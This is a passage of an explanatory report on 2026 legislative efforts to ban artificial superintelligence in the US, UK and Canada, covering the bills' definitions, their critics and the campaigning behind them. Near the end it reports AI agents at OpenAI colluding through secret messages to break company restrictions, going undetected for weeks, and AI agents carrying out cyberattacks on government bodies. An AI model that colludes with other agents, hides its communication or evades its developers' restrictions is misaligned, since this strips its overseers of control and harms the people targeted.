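The definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the usual one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches human performance AGI, and Brockman had suggested that such a system was already on sale. The second half of the definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is close to the wording of MIRI's draft, which refers to the destruction of humanity. The similarity suggests that the drafters may have read MIRI's work.

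### The case against the US bill

The bill had little chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Republicans who controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker AI laws. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

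President Trump opposed the whole approach for two reasons. He sees AI as a race that one country will win, and said that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. In a speech to the UN General Assembly that week, he also repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His first argument is reasonable if the winner can control what it builds, since a government would be foolish to give a rival such an advantage. If nobody can control it, winning achieves nothing, so much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. His second argument is about sovereignty, and a treaty like MIRI's would let foreign inspectors into American data centres, though it would also let American inspectors into Chinese ones.

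Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington when Sanders and Casar presented the bill, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for something more modest, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a different accusation in November, when Amodei published his plan for slowing AI down. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. This is a fair worry about a law that requires expensive tests, because Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. It applies much less to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop Anthropic's main work along with everyone else's.

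The most detailed criticism came from the libertarian magazine Reason, where Del Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", of which it lists six. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people, modify its own functions, and help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No one could develop, fund or possess such a system. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Schlangen concluded that by the sponsors' own account the leading companies' models would be illegal. He also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations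 as well as intentional ones.

Schlangen's main point is strong. Supporters might reply that a bill meant to stop dangerous development should cover existing dangerous systems, and that the new department could supervise the removal of their dangerous abilities. But Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A company reading the definition could not easily tell which of its models it would be allowed to keep. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by letting people keep using existing models on monitored chips, although its limits on training are much stricter.

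Some people who shared the sponsors' fears also stopped short of supporting a ban in American law. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said the problem needed "a more measured approach". He agreed with them on the need for a deal with China, and three weeks earlier had called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable and verifiable agreement to end reckless competition over AI.

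In November Casar began to talk about a narrower bill. He wrote "Ban RSI" on X, short for recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this one subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. It would avoid the new department and the broad definition of superintelligence, but it would still need to separate prohibited self-improvement from the programming help AI already provides at every large laboratory. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

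A narrower bill might also make the issue less partisan. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Campaigners had reason to be pleased, but Republicans will find it harder to vote for a ban as it becomes something Democratic candidates must support.

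### Sobel's bill in Britain

British politicians had been discussing superintelligence for longer. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that experts disagreed about superintelligent systems but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The following month Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In February Luciana Berger asked the government when superintelligence would arrive. Its spokesman said that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

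On 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders's announcement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a lawyer who specialises in parliamentary drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligence would be like a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres, under nobody's command.

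The two bills have the same aim but define the danger differently:

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Sobel's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading human authorities |
| Systems that might lead to it | Ban on any system with one of six listed traits | Monitoring and restrictions |
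| Punishment | Up to 20 years in prison for people, the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Large fines or prison |
| Action abroad | US policy to seek agreements banning it everywhere | A duty on the government to seek a global ban |

Sobel's definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, depends on what a system could do to a country's institutions, so it is less likely to cover an ordinary chatbot by accident. But a regulator could not test for that capability before a system existed, which is why MIRI's draft limits computing power and research instead.

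On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement.

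The letter helps to show whether lawmakers who signed the mild statement about regulation in ControlAI's earlier campaign would also support a ban. By May, lgonza had counted 93 members of the two Houses of Parliament who backed that statement. If most of the letter's 70 signatories came from that group, roughly three-quarters of the group had accepted the stronger demand. Some signatories may have been new supporters, so the real proportion could be lower. But 70 members would not have signed if asking for a ban damaged politicians as much as many moderates had feared.

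### The government's refusal

The British government said straight away it would not support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

Narayan gave his reasons at the Labour Party conference a few weeks later. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He saw no point in passing a bill for its own sake.

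Neither argument is very good. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer in Britain may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright law is meant to protect writers and artists, so it would not stop a company that paid them all from training a dangerous system. A shortage of data centres is a more effective obstacle for now, but the government is trying to attract more. Narayan could have made a stronger argument from the same facts, which is that a British ban would do little by itself to reduce the danger because hardly any company trains its largest models in Britain. Supporters of the ban mostly accept this, and present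 the bill as a first step towards an international agreement.

Burnham was more interested in diplomacy. He told the same conference that Britain would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and then develop a global code covering its benefits and risks. Such a code could be anything from a list of principles to a treaty with inspections, so it was too early to say whether he had moved towards the campaigners.

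### What happened to the second reading

Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it. Sobel had introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an ordinary MP ten minutes to argue for a new law but doesn't guarantee time to debate it afterwards. Such bills usually come near the end of a long list on a Friday, and when time runs out a single MP can block one by calling "object".

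The evidence is indirect. Six days after the scheduled date, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate due that afternoon as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before. But the description may not be reliable, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a Commons debate involving the same MP for the evening of 26 October. Either the October debate did not go ahead or the November one was not the first. In any case, a private member's bill that the government opposes very rarely becomes law.

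Lake, who represents the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to ask the government to restrict the development of what he called runaway machine intelligence, introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and lead international talks. Backbench debates like his cannot change the law, but they can put pressure on ministers. They also require a minister to answer in public, which ControlAI's private briefings did not.

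### The Canadian campaign

In Canada, ControlAI asked lawmakers from the start to support a ban. Its *Campaign Statement* calls on the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" system that would prohibit superintelligence, and to make protecting Canadians from it a national security priority. The campaign launched with the support of 33 politicians, including the Liberal MP Judy Sgro, the Conservatives Joël Godin and William Stevenson, and the senators Colin Deacon and Kim Pate. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec.

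The Canadian list is therefore shorter than the British one, but each name on it means more because the Canadian lawmakers were asking for a new policy, while the British lawmakers were only asking the government to keep an existing promise.

Parliamentary committees had already held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, credits the group's work with bringing them about. The witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture, told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, and that an international agreement should restrict steps towards it, such as recursive self-improvement. His colleague Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, spoke next.

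ControlAI's claim that it caused the hearings is plausible, since its staff had briefed many Canadian lawmakers and several witnesses had ties to the group. But this is the group's own account, and committees choose subjects for many reasons. One local advantage was Samuel Buteau, who leads the group's Canadian work. He had been a safety scientist at Mila in Montreal, where he worked with Yoshua Bengio, one of Canada's most famous scientists.

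### What prompted the bills

The origins of the British bill are easier to trace than those of the American one. ControlAI wrote the text, briefed the lawmakers and published their letter to Burnham, and Sobel has written that he joined its coalition. Parliamentary interest did not depend on the alarming incidents of summer 2026, since Lord Hunt's debate on a moratorium took place in January and the Canadian hearings had begun before that. ControlAI grew out of the wider circle around the rationalists, so that circle can take much of the credit. MIRI's part in the British bill is less clear. It had argued for a ban for years and gave evidence in Canada, but ControlAI did most of the work with British lawmakers.

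The incidents probably explain why more than 70 members were willing to sign in September. Sobel called them an early warning shot. Breese says Burnham's government came under pressure from cyberattacks by American companies' AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Another source of pressure was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lake mentioned an engineer who had left Anthropic with a similar warning. Coxon's argument resembles MIRI's, but politicians and newspapers paid attention to him because he had worked at an AI company.

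In the United States, the sponsors of a proposed ban on artificial superintelligence begin their case with recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes one that became known in July, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release also says that people had recently used AI to create new viruses. It does not name any rationalist organisation.

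Sanders and Casar's other main argument was that their bill would make AI companies keep their own promises. OpenAI and Meta had said they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Moderates had spent years encouraging companies to write such safety frameworks, often as an alternative to stricter laws. Sanders and Casar were now using the frameworks to argue for a ban, which few of those moderates had asked for.

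Support from AI company employees gave the bill credibility. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported it because he thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people should not take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. He made clear that he was not speaking for his employer.

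The companies' leaders had less influence on the bills than the timing might suggest. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 17 September that a heated global debate had begun in the past week, with several company heads calling for action. By then Sanders had announced his bill and Sobel had introduced his. Amodei and the others made the subject harder for Congress to ignore, but they wanted slower development under government supervision, not a ban.

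The Future of Life Institute had helped to make a ban on superintelligence respectable. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public supported building it. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon signed. The institute has links to the rationalists, including its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI donor, but it is a separate organisation with its own campaigns. Politicians such as Beyer named Hinton as their reason for concern, and he had reached his conclusions after a career in neural networks, not through LessWrong.

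Casar's later interest in recursive self-improvement has more mixed origins. The mathematician I.J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Yudkowsky made it central to his warnings in the 2000s, when few politicians had heard of it. Casar wrote his post the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR began as part of an organisation Paul Christiano founded.
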